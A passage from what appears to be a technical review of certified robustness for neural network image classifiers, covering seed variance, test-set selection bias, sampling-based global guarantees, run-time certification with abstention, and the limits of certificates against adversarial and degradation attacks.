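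The spread is so large partly because Le and Cao measured it at a radius of 0.007, where the mean is falling steeply. It drops from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If one network loses its robustness at a radius 0.001 smaller than another's, a difference of perhaps 15%, their scores at 0.007 may therefore differ by about 30 points. An assessor who reads only those scores could not tell how close the two radii are.

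The weak correlations for Mars are less informative than they seem. Chance alone gives a score on 50 inputs a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is more than the networks differed by at most radii. Two tests of this size would therefore often rank the networks differently, even if some seeds were truly better. With only ten networks, the correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. The scores also include misclassified inputs, because the property that Le and Cao verified compares the output with the network's own label, and this could matter at an accuracy of 84%.

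Le and Cao list eleven papers on certified robustness that report improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and argue that such gains are unconvincing when seeds alone cause a larger spread. A statistical test strongly supports this comparison for MNIST. For Mars, they tested only the largest of the six standard deviations, 11.8 points, and found it significantly above 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not above 9.85 (p = 0.17). Picking the largest of six makes the first result look stronger than it is.

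A more serious problem with the argument is that Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas the papers on their list propose methods for obtaining certified networks. Mao and colleagues trained networks for certification with three seeds for each of six methods, on three data sets. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.68 points. For methods of this kind, a gain of several points is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds. Smaller gains may well be explained by it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two best methods averaged 64.00% and 63.96%, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.27. The benchmark does not cover randomized smoothing or Lipschitz-bounded networks, so it can't show whether seeds explain the gains in the listed papers that use them.

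None of this weakens the certificates for an assessor with one finished network. A proof applies to that network's parameters, however training produced them, and the binomial bound for that network also holds. A retrained network needs new proofs, even if the developer changed only the seed and the accuracy is the same to a tenth of a point.

When a claim is about the training method, the networks are the sample. Assuming a roughly normal spread, the method's average at a radius of 0.007, estimated from the ten MNIST networks, is between about 34% and 75%, and the next network could score almost anything. Testing each network on more inputs would barely narrow the range for the average, so the assessor would need more networks.

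### Choosing a network by its test results

If a developer trains ten networks and deploys the one with the best test score, the usual bound no longer holds for that network, because its score is probably partly due to luck. Suppose all ten have a population certified accuracy of 78% and luck affects each score independently. The best score on 1,000 inputs will be about 80%, and the chance that the chosen network's 95% bound is too high will be 40% instead of 5%.

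Networks tested on the same inputs tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues found that six MNIST networks trained by different methods all had certificates at a radius of 0.1 for 9,743 of 10,000 test images, and that none of the six had one for 93 others. If the networks failed independently, the expected numbers would be 9,062 and zero. This overlap reduces the chance of a false bound, but the assessor seldom knows by how much.

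If the assessor knows the number of candidates, they can divide the error allowance δ by it. For ten networks, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the exact bound for a score of 78.0% drops from 75.7% to 74.4%. The reduction is small, but the correction has to count every network that the developer compared on the test set, including the discarded ones. Tuning makes this hard because, if each round of changes depends on the previous test result, nobody can list all the networks that the developer might have ended up with.

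Kaulen and colleagues found such reuse to be common. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), for example, tuned a method directly on the evaluation sets of two reduced versions of ImageNet and cited four earlier papers that had done the same. According to Mao and colleagues, each published result in their comparison is the best of three seeds.

Tuning can also favour a seed that nobody deliberately selected. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated its interval-bound training with ten seeds. For both MNIST networks, the published figure was the highest of the ten, which the paper attributes to tuning the settings on that seed. The benchmark of Mao and colleagues, which used one fixed seed for its main results, shows a similar pattern. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method, data set and radius, the main result is above the average of three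 seeds, by at most 0.67 points. The bias seems small for networks trained for certification. For networks like those of Le and Cao, whose scores differ by tens of points between seeds, the best score is almost useless for predicting the result of another training run.

When an assessor judges one particular network, the developer can choose its seed in any way, provided that the final bound comes from a random sample that played no part in the choice. Le and Cao argue against ever selecting a seed after verification, but that goes too far for this kind of assessment. In their own MNIST results, the network that did best on one half of the inputs was also better on the other half, so selection did find better networks.

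### Test inputs that resemble each other

The binomial bound also fails if the test inputs are not independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the classifier will usually pass or fail on all of them together. Suppose the 1,000 test inputs are 50 clips of 20 frames each, and the frames of a clip always share the same outcome. The assessor then has only 50 independent outcomes, of which 39 are passes. Certified accuracy is still 78.0%, but the exact bound falls from 75.7% to about 66%.

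Outcomes for frames in the same clip are usually only partly correlated. A common formula for the effective sample size is m/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where m is the total number of frames, k is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a clip. At ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 frames provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. This gives a rough idea of how much information is lost, but ρ is an estimate, so a bound based on it is not exact.

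The assessor can avoid estimating ρ in two ways. One is to pick one frame at random from each clip and apply the exact bound to those 50 outcomes. The other is to calculate the share of certified frames in each clip and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 shares, which is valid because the inequality allows any values between 0 and 1. An average share of 78% then gives a lower bound of 60.7%. Both methods require the clips themselves to be independent, which they are not if they all come from one afternoon's drive. *CORE-RL* likewise counts whole episodes of a policy's behaviour instead of individual steps.

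Medical data raise the same problem when one patient contributes several scans. Dependence most weakens claims about very low failure rates, because these claims need large samples, which are easiest to collect as long recordings. If 30,000 frames come from 100 independent drives and none shows a failure, the assessor can say only that fewer than about 3% of drives sampled in the same way would produce a failure. The same result on 30,000 independent frames would be evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 frames.

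## Claims about inputs that were never tested

An operator may want to know about a particular new photograph, not only the rate at which new inputs pass. The assessor's proofs cover that photograph only if it lies inside one of the certified balls, which almost never happens with images.

### How little the certified balls cover

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, so the possible images form a cube with sides of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions. A ball of radius 8/255 in the maximum norm is a smaller cube with sides of length 16/255, so it fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space. If a verifier certified all 10,000 test images at this radius, the balls together would fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the space.

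This number makes the proofs look worse than they are, because nearly every point of the large cube is noise that no camera produces. It matters more whether new photographs lie close to test photographs, and they hardly ever do. To fall inside a ball of radius 8/255, a new image must match the test image to within eight brightness steps at all 3,072 values. An image that is nine steps brighter on average lies outside, and so does one in which a sharp edge has moved by a pixel. Even a second photograph of the same motionless scene can fall outside. If the two pictures differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of three steps, the chance that all 3,072 differences stay within eight steps is less than one in a million.

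Certified radii are similarly small in the Euclidean norm. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by a tenth of the brightness range at every value are about 5.5 apart, roughly 40 times the commonly used radius of 36/255. For full-size ImageNet images, which have 150,528 values, the same difference puts them about 39 apart, far above the maximum certifiable radius of 0.95 for smoothing with σ = 0.25.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) conclude in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that no finite set of balls can practically cover the inputs of an image classifier. The untested inputs that do fall inside a ball are mainly near-duplicates of tested ones, such as consecutive frames from a fixed camera.

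Covering the input space with balls is feasible when a network has very few inputs. If it has five, each between 0 and 1, 100,000 balls of radius 0.05 in the maximum norm fill the space. But neighbouring balls touch, so a verifier could certify all of them only if the classifier gave the same label everywhere.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for any number of inputs and any radius. If the classifier labels one input A and another B, the straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label is A at the start and B at the end, so it changes at some step. The inputs just before and after that step lie within ε of each other and have different labels, so the classifier is not locally robust at either.

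The argument needs a connected input space, in which small steps lead from any input to any other. Image files store brightness only in whole steps of 1/255, but the argument still works for any radius of at least 1/255. At a smaller radius, the ball contains no image except its centre, so robustness holds trivially. In the two-pixel classifier, the score at (0.6, 0.7) is exactly zero, and an arbitrarily small increase in x₁ changes the label there.

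Izza and Marques-Silva infer that nobody can certify the robustness of a classifier that uses more than one label, and they call attempts to do so "necessarily futile". In their view, the verification competition yields verdicts of "robust" only because its random test inputs miss the points where robustness fails. They also searched for such points in networks with discrete inputs, allowing only the smallest possible change to an input, and found them in every experiment.

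The theorem is correct, and it rules out any claim that a classifier is robust at a fixed radius on all inputs. But the conclusion about certification doesn't follow, because a certificate at a test image covers only one ball and stays true however many inputs elsewhere lie near a boundary. The competition also concerns particular inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certified robustness from Cohen and colleagues, who require only that the prediction be constant in some set around each input. That set can shrink as the input approaches a boundary.

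Izza and Marques-Silva disagree with those who object to the theorem because only realistic inputs matter. They argue that people infer the distribution of realistic inputs from a negligible part of the space and may get it wrong, and that an unlikely input is still possible. They are right about unlikely inputs, so a claim about realistic inputs usually has to allow for exceptions. Getting the distribution wrong matters less for the binomial bound, which needs a random sample but no description of the distribution. It is still a serious problem if the system in use receives inputs from a different distribution than the sample.

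### Restricting the claim to confident predictions

One way to make the claim achievable is to exempt inputs near the boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, do this with the network's confidence. Many classifiers convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and the confidence is the largest of these numbers. For a threshold κ, the property is

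for every x and x′: conf(x) > κ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x).

The walk from A to B no longer refutes the claim, because the confidence can fall below κ before the label changes. Networks can also have an explicit option to abstain near the boundary, as in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021).

The two-pixel classifier satisfies the property. With two labels and scores of s and 0, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). At a radius of 0.1, a permitted change moves the score by at most 0.7, so every input with a score further than 0.7 from zero keeps its label. A score of 0.7 corresponds to 66.8% confidence, so the claim holds for every prediction with confidence above that, including predictions for untested inputs.

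*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the property by requiring equal labels only when both predictions are confident. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 58.7%, because the score has to cross the uncertain zone on both sides of the boundary. The weaker version may let an attacker turn an uncertain correct prediction into a confident wrong one, which the original version rules out.

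The same confidence threshold can mean different things for different networks. Multiplying both scores of the two-pixel classifier by ten leaves every label and every distance to the decision boundary unchanged, but raises the threshold from 66.8% to 99.9%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many real inputs exceed the threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Their program, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest gap above which no permitted change alters the label. For one MNIST network of 100 neurons, at a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, this gap was 80% to 81% of the largest that any input can produce, while the most confident image in the data set reached only 73%. These figures are averages over classes, but they suggest that the guarantee covers few real digits, if any. At a radius of 0.05, the required gap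 fell to between 57% and 58%, so the guarantee covered at least some real images.

Across Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's experiments, which include changes such as shifts and added patches, the upper bound on the required lead averaged 0.9 times the lead of the most confident image. They see this as evidence that the guarantees apply to realistic inputs. But the guarantees could still exclude nearly all images, because few may have leads that close to the maximum.

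### Bounding the probability of exceptions

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, keep the confidence threshold and also allow a small probability of exceptions. Their procedure draws random inputs and maps each input x to a point on a plane, with coordinates given by the confidence conf(x) and the distance ρ(x) to the nearest input with a different label.

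For a required radius ε and a threshold κ, an exception is an input with ρ(x) < ε and conf(x) ≥ κ. On the plane, these inputs occupy a corner region with one vertical and one horizontal edge, whose positions depend on ε and κ. Blohm and colleagues want a bound that holds for all such regions at once, so the assessor can choose ε and κ after seeing the data.

The bound on the probability of an exception comes from an idea in computational geometry, the ε-net. Since ε already stands for the radius here, η stands for the probability. A sample is an η-net if it has at least one point in every corner region whose probability is η or more. If an η-net contains no exception for some choice of ε and κ, the probability of an exception for that choice is therefore below η.

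A large enough random sample is very likely to be an η-net. To see why, imagine drawing a second sample of the same size, s. If the first sample missed a region of probability η, the second would usually have at least sη/2 points there. But in a random split of all 2s points into two halves, the chance that so many points from one region all land in the second half is at most 2^(−sη/2). There are infinitely many regions, yet they can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s points. The chance that the sample misses any region of probability η or more is therefore at most about

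(2s)² × 2^(−sη/2).

A small correction covers cases where the second sample has fewer points in the region than expected. With a permitted error of 0.005, the required sample is 989,534 inputs for η = 0.0001 and 31,635 for η = 0.0025. The number of pixels and the size of the network do not affect these figures, because the regions always lie on a plane.

So far the bound is on the share of all inputs that are both confident and insufficiently robust. An operator who sees a confident prediction wants the share among confident inputs only. If at least a share p of all inputs reaches the threshold κ, then

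P(ρ(X) < ε | conf(X) ≥ κ) < η/p.

Blohm and colleagues set p to 0.01 for the larger sample and 0.05 for the smaller, which guarantees that fewer than 1% and 5% of the confident inputs, respectively, have a different label within the radius. They use the same sample to determine how high κ can go before too few inputs reach it. That step has its own error allowance of 0.005, so the whole guarantee holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee is much stronger for thresholds that many inputs reach. If half of all inputs reach the threshold, the larger sample limits the share of exceptions to below 0.02%.

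The operator can turn the sample into a look-up table. For a new input with confidence κ, the table gives the smallest ρ(x) among all sampled inputs that were at least as confident. The probability that a new input is less robust than its entry is below η times the number of different radii in the table. The longest table in the experiments had 60 different radii, which gives a bound of 0.6%. This bound applies to untested inputs, but it only limits how often the table is wrong, and nothing alerts the operator when it is wrong about a particular input.

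### The price of choosing afterwards

An assessor who fixes one radius and one threshold in advance needs far fewer samples. If about 46,000 independent inputs include no exceptions, the earlier formula for a sample without failures gives 99% confidence that the probability of an exception is below 0.0001. The η-net requires more than 21 times as many inputs.

An assessor can also list 100 pairs of radius and threshold beforehand and apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the requirement only to about 92,000. This would be enough for most assessments, since an assessor rarely needs more than a few radii. The η-net is worth using mainly for a look-up table that has to follow the data closely.

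Both calculations require a sample with no exceptions for the chosen pair, so one unusual image among a million can force the assessor to accept a much smaller radius. The binomial bound for a preset pair can allow a few exceptions if the sample is larger.

### The trials on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee on ten networks of each of four designs, ranging from 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. Half the networks had ordinary training and half adversarial. In each of 230 trials, they derived the guarantee from one set of images and checked it against the 10,000 standard test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials.

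The 19 failures seem to be of two kinds. In nine trials, the share of exceptions among confident test images exceeded the promised 1%, reaching 1.7% at worst. In the other ten, too many test images were less robust than the look-up table indicated. The violations are small, and some may be due to chance. At the highest permitted threshold, only about 100 of the 10,000 test images may remain, so two exceptions would make the share 2%.

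Blohm and colleagues trace five of the failures to a single split of the data and suspect a similar cause for eight more. They exclude the two affected groups of trials, which leaves five failures in 180, or 2.8%. But they chose these groups after seeing the failures, so 19 in 230, or 8.3%, seems the fairer figure. The guaranteed error rate was 1%, although repeated trials on the same network and data are not independent tests of it.

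Because 10,000 test images are too few to check probabilities near 0.0001, the trials could easily miss a true rate two or three times as high.

### An attack used as the robustness check

The guarantee depends on ρ(x), the distance to the nearest input with a different label. In 150 of the 230 trials, Blohm and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. As with DeepFool, the estimate is an upper limit on ρ(x), so a corner region can appear to contain no exceptions when it contains many.

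Mu and Lim (2025) warn in *Get Global Guarantees* that attack results may also rank networks wrongly, particularly if adversarial training has adapted some of them to the attack.

With this check, an assessor can claim only that few confident inputs have an adversarial example within the radius that the attack would find. The trials cannot show how many inputs have adversarial examples that the attack misses, because Blohm and colleagues used the same attack on the test images. If the attack missed adversarial examples in the sample, it probably missed some in the test images too.

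The other 80 trials used auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on linear relaxation, which computes lower bounds on ρ(x). Every true exception is therefore counted as one, so the guarantee covers all attacks within the radius if the verifier is sound. Two of these trials failed, compared with 17 of the 150 that used the attack. The difference may not be due to the verifier, because the verifier trials also had the looser limit of 5% instead of 1%.

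The verifier's drawback is that it is slow. Checking 31,635 images took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters. At that rate, the 989,534 images needed for the stricter guarantee would take more than five days. That is practical for a single assessment of an important system, and an assessor who wants to make a claim about attacks in general should prefer the verifier to a faster check that uses an attack.

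### Noisy copies instead of fresh images

The theorem also assumes independent draws from the distribution of inputs, but Blohm and colleagues did not have 989,534 independent images. They held back a fifth of the training images (12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10), drew from these at random, and added noise with a standard deviation of 8/256. In the larger CIFAR-10 samples, each image therefore appears about 99 times on average, with different noise each time.

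Copies of one image tend to have similar robustness and confidence. In the worst case, all copies of an image behave identically, so the sample contains only 10,000 independent results. Solving the formula for η with s = 10,000 then gives about 0.007 instead of 0.0001. With p = 0.01, this raises the limit on exceptions among confident inputs from 1% to 72%, which is almost useless. A limit of 1% would still hold for confidence thresholds that at least 72% of inputs reach.

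Copies don't behave identically, so the real loss is smaller, but there is no simple way to calculate it from the data. The noise also changes the distribution, since a camera may never produce such noisy images. Blohm and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee with a penalty for the difference between two distributions, but they do not measure that difference here.

The trials are still fairly good evidence that noisy copies can stand in for test images from the same data set, but they don't support the stated probabilities. To claim those probabilities, an assessor needs independent inputs, even if there are only enough for one preset radius and threshold.

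### Exact proofs for all confident inputs

Exact verification avoids sampling. The verifier runs two copies of the network, one on x and one on x′, and tries to prove that no permitted pair breaks the property. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues did this for small networks trained on tabular data. They proved that a network that predicts credit risk is robust for all predictions above about 75% confidence.

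The two copies receive nearly the same input, so TwoSafe, the newer tool from Athavale and colleagues, also tracks the difference between them through every layer. This gives tighter bounds than bounding each copy separately. TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds to prove the original property for a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The proof covers all predictions above 60% confidence at a radius of 0.001.

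At a radius of 0.01, the same proof succeeded only for predictions above 99% confidence. This radius is only 0.5% of the input range, compared with about 3% for the usual image radius of 8/255. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, a proof at radius 0.001 and 70% confidence took almost two hours and covered only part of the input space. Work on faster methods continues, for example in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

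### Other sampling methods

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, handled larger networks by answering an easier question. They took 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class and estimated how often a random change of up to 0.04 would leave the network's scores almost unchanged. The averages ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. An assessor can conclude little about attacks from these averages, because a ball in which 99.9% of random changes are harmless can still contain an adversarial example.

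The error bound is also weaker than it looks. Levy and colleagues report a probability of at most 0.16% that the average is more than five points too high, but they assume a normal distribution and use a much narrower range of values than 0 to 1. For 100 values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality only limits that probability to 61%. The highest score in the study, for aeroplanes, does not represent the whole class because the sample contained only one model, the Airbus A320-200.

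The table gives the largest network in each study:

| Study | What the result covers | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | All confident predictions | 50 neurons |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | All confident predictions | 500 ReLUs |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | All predictions above a calculated confidence | 2,077 neurons |
| Levy and colleagues | Random changes, on average | 797,788 parameters |
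| Blohm and colleagues | Confident predictions, with rare exceptions | 9.5 million parameters |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because a network usually has many more parameters than neurons. The radii also differ. Still, the gap in size is wide enough to show that only methods that allow exceptions can currently handle large image classifiers.

An assessor who lacks enough independent images might be able to generate them. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose sampling from a probabilistic program, a model that builds each example of a class through a series of random choices. They then bound the share of generated inputs whose label changes under more than a chosen fraction of random perturbations. An assessor can draw as many independent inputs as the bound requires, but the result applies only to the program's distribution.

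Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, had a similar idea, using neural networks that generate images of digits. They considered a full robustness check infeasible because it would take tens of thousands of local proofs at up to a few minutes each. Running that many proofs is now more feasible, at least for small networks. Blohm and colleagues ran the verifier on 31,635 images in about eight minutes for a network with 39,000 parameters.

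Fijalkow and Gupta measured plain accuracy on generated digits. One classifier correctly labelled 99.8% of the MNIST test images, 98.9% of the images from a standard generator, and 92.8% of those from a generator trained on rotated and shifted digits. Flaws in the generated images may explain part of the drop. When five people looked at 100 of them, four images were unrecognisable or led to a wrong answer. With that many doubtful labels, an assessor could not support a claim that exceptions are rarer than 1%.

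## Certifying each input during operation

To avoid the unnoticed errors of a look-up table, an operator can certify every input the system receives and withhold the prediction whenever certification fails. Mangal and colleagues write such a system as

F⊥(x) = F(x) if F has a certificate at x with radius ε, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ stands for abstention. The check needs no true label, so it can run on live inputs. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call this online certification, and point out that it requires a fallback, such as a human reviewer, for every input on which the system abstains.

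### A network with a built-in check

In many systems, this is practical only if the check is about as fast as the prediction. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* achieves this by giving the network one more class, "abstain", whose score comes from a Lipschitz bound. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be a number such that yᵢ changes by at most Kᵢ times the distance the input moves. If class j has the highest score, the score for abstaining is

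y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other classes i.

Within distance ε of the input, the score of class j can fall by at most Kⱼε, and the score of any other class i can rise by at most Kᵢε. If yⱼ is above y⊥, no other class can outscore class j within that distance, so the input is certified. Otherwise the network abstains.

Suppose that "car" scores 5.0, "truck" scores 3.8, every other class scores less, and each Kᵢ is 1. At a radius of 0.5, abstaining scores 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8, so the network returns "car". At a radius of 0.7, abstaining scores 5.2, so the network abstains. That may be too cautious, because the change that lowers the "car" score most is not necessarily the one that raises the "truck" score most. A refined version bounds the difference between the two scores directly. If the difference changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, as in the formula of Brau and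 colleagues, abstaining scores 4.8 at a radius of 0.7 and the network returns "car".

The developer calculates the bounds once, after training, so checking a new input takes almost no extra time. But ordinary training produces bounds too large to be useful. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the calculated Lipschitz constant was above ten million, so even a lead of 10 points would give a radius below one millionth. Training with the extra class lowers the constant because "abstain" is never the correct label, so training penalizes the network for every image it cannot certify. The constant for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was 15.8.

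*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* also reports how long four methods took to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255:

| Method | Total time | Average per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain class with one Lipschitz bound | 0.4 seconds | 0.04 milliseconds | 58.4% |
| Separate Lipschitz bound for each image | 5.8 seconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 51.3% |
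| Linear relaxation | 42 minutes | 0.25 seconds | 50.9% |
| Randomized smoothing | 10 hours | 3.7 seconds | 64.2% |

### Which methods are fast enough

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues considered smoothing, constraint solving and linear relaxation too slow for use during operation. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues largely agreed. They considered relaxations still too slow even for systems that can tolerate an occasional delay, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes a single run of the network. How much this matters depends on the system, since a hospital that reads one scan a minute can wait several seconds for smoothing but a vehicle cannot.

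Faster versions of smoothing have appeared since, but the betting method still needed an average of 531 runs of the network per image. The quickest methods of 2026 drop the guarantee for each input, and that guarantee is the reason for certifying during operation.

Lipschitz networks have improved more. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 has risen from the 58.4% in the table to 81.7%, which LipNeXt achieved with the help of generated training images. Hu and colleagues trained versions of LipNeXt with one and two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. But on ImageNet, even the largest version would answer correctly on only 41.2% of images at this radius with no attacker present. Brau and colleagues write that the attention layers in transformers, the design behind many current image models, have no Lipschitz bound, and that nobody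 has certified a transformer at comparable radii.

All these results are for the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz bound in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* is loose. Interval bounds are the natural substitute because they take only about twice the computation of a prediction, but they fail to certify some inputs that branch and bound can. For the MTL-IBP network described earlier, certified accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower without branch and bound.

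*A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) proposes a compromise that uses fast checks where they suffice and an exact check for the remaining inputs. The system then abstains less often, but it may take a long time on the hardest inputs.

### What the operator knows when an input passes

Suppose the system receives x, which may be an altered version of an original input x₀. If x passes the check and the attacker changed x₀ by at most ε, the system returns the label that the classifier would have given x₀. Mangal and colleagues prove this from the fact that the certificate covers every input within ε of x, including x₀.

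The theorem requires a sound certifier and a limit on the attacker. It does not require a random sample of inputs or any assumption about their source, so a new camera or a change of season cannot invalidate it. With a smoothed classifier, there is also a chance of at most α that the sampled noise produces a false certificate.

If the original input would also have passed, the protection extends to changes of up to 2ε. Suppose x₀ and x both pass and are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint lies within ε of each, so its label must equal both F(x₀) and F(x), which are therefore the same. An attacker who can change such an input by up to 2ε may cause an abstention but cannot obtain a different answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* calls this property global robustness.

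### Attacked inputs can pass too

In stating their theorem, Mangal and colleagues say that an input that passes is not an adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to presenting certificates this way. They argue that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has tampered with the input, because an attacked input can also have one.

The two-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. The original input (0.8, 0.5) has label A and lies 0.28 from the decision boundary in the Euclidean norm. An attacker moves it by 0.5, to (0.5, 0.9), which has label B and lies 0.22 from the boundary. If the system checks a radius of 0.1, the altered input passes. The theorem still holds, because the attacker's change was five times the radius.

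Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction does not change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius, but they doubt that an operator can know this. Certified radii are often so small that a person would not notice a somewhat larger change. For example, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by two brightness steps is hard to see, yet it moves the image three times as far as the usual Euclidean radius. An attacker can also rotate the image or submit a new picture that has no original.

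Mangal and colleagues defend the limit as a minimum requirement for systems that face attackers. A broader guarantee would need a formal definition of when two images look alike, and they argue that nobody can supply one. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

The two groups also use "adversarial" differently. Mangal and colleagues call an input adversarial if its prediction differs from that of the original, whereas Cullen and colleagues call it adversarial if its prediction is wrong. If the classifier already mislabels an image, an attacked copy can receive the same wrong label and a certificate without contradicting the theorem.

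Cullen and colleagues are right that the phrase "not an adversarial example" invites misunderstanding. They worry that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protections, and they call the result "security theater". But the claim that a certificate has no bearing on security goes too far, because a certificate rules out every successful attack within the radius, so an attacker who wants a different answer must make a larger change. An assessor can therefore state that no change within the radius altered the answer, but not that the input is clean or the answer correct.

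An operator has reason to doubt that a separate detector will reliably recognise attacked inputs. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector that works against changes of size ε could be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of half that size, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any then known, so those results were probably overstated.

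Certificates may even help attackers by showing them where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used this information to find successful changes with a median size more than 10% smaller than those found by other attacks, and recommended keeping certificates confidential. These changes all lie outside the certified balls, so the guarantee still holds, but smaller changes are harder to notice. It seems sensible for a live system to return only a label or an abstention, without the radius, and for the developer to give verdicts on individual test inputs to the assessor instead of publishing them. This secrecy helps little if the attacker has the network, because anyone with a Lipschitz network can calculate its certificates.

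### How often the system still answers under attack

An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to prevent one. To see when the system keeps answering, suppose that the classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius 2ε, and that an attacker changes x₀ to x. For any x′ within the radius of x,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ 2ε.

Both x and x′ therefore have the same label as x₀, so the classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε. The system still answers if the certifier can prove this.

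If an input is certified at radius 2ε, any input within ε of it is robust at radius ε, but the verifier may not be able to certify that second input. With a Lipschitz bound it always can, because a change of size ε uses up at most half of the lead needed to certify 2ε. It also can with interval bounds in the maximum norm, which never become looser when the verifier moves to a smaller cube inside the original one. Linear relaxation doesn't guarantee this in general, because the verifier may choose different lines for the smaller region. Branch and bound can time out before it finishes. In smoothing, the true radius shrinks by at most ε, but the estimate from a finite number of noisy copies may fall just short of ε.

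For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. An operator who checks each input at 36/255 can combine these figures as follows, assuming that no permitted change alters the true label:

| System | Attack | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| No check | Up to 36/255 | At least 81.7% | At most 18.3% |
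| Check at 36/255 | None | 81.7% | At most 7.3% |
| Check at 36/255 | Up to 36/255 | At least 68.6% | At most 7.3% |

The system abstains on the remaining inputs. With the check, an attacker cannot cause any wrong answers beyond those the classifier would have given anyway. However, the share of correct answers falls by 11 percentage points when there is no attack, and the guaranteed share under attack falls by 13.1 points. The check is therefore worth using where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. For a system that must always answer, the unchecked network has the better guarantee.

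The loss of accuracy is greater on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, 55.2% of answers are correct with the check when there is no attack, but only 39.2% are guaranteed to be correct under attack.

A better verifier can reduce this loss only up to a point. Suppose the classifier is not robust at x₀ with radius 2ε, so it gives a different label to some x′ within that distance. The attacker can submit the midpoint between x₀ and x′. This midpoint is within ε of two points with different labels, so even an exact verifier must reject it. With an exact verifier, the share of correct answers under the worst attack therefore equals the true robust accuracy at 2ε.

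In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) demonstrated degradation attacks on certified networks. They describe any defence based on local robustness checks as inherently over-cautious, because it also rejects inputs whose label the attacker could not have changed. Lorenz and colleagues showed that tampering with 1% of the training data can also reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points.

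The fallback must be able to handle these rejected inputs. If the LipNeXt system received 10,000 images a day like those in CIFAR-10, it would send at most about 1,830 to human reviewers in normal operation and about 3,140 under attack. If the reviewers cannot keep up during an attack, the attacker has effectively shut down part of the service without causing any wrong answers.

### What still has to come from a sample

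The assessor has to use labelled test inputs to estimate how often the system will abstain and how often its answers will be correct, because the certificate for a live input gives neither rate. These tests have to use the same certifier and time limit as the live system.

Suppose the verifier in the running example also certifies 10 of the 50 mislabelled inputs. The system then answers on 790 of the 1,000 inputs, 780 correctly, and abstains on the other 210. Its accuracy on the accepted inputs is 98.7%. Exact binomial bounds, each with 95% confidence, put this accuracy at about 97.9% or higher in the sampled population and the abstention rate at about 23% or lower.

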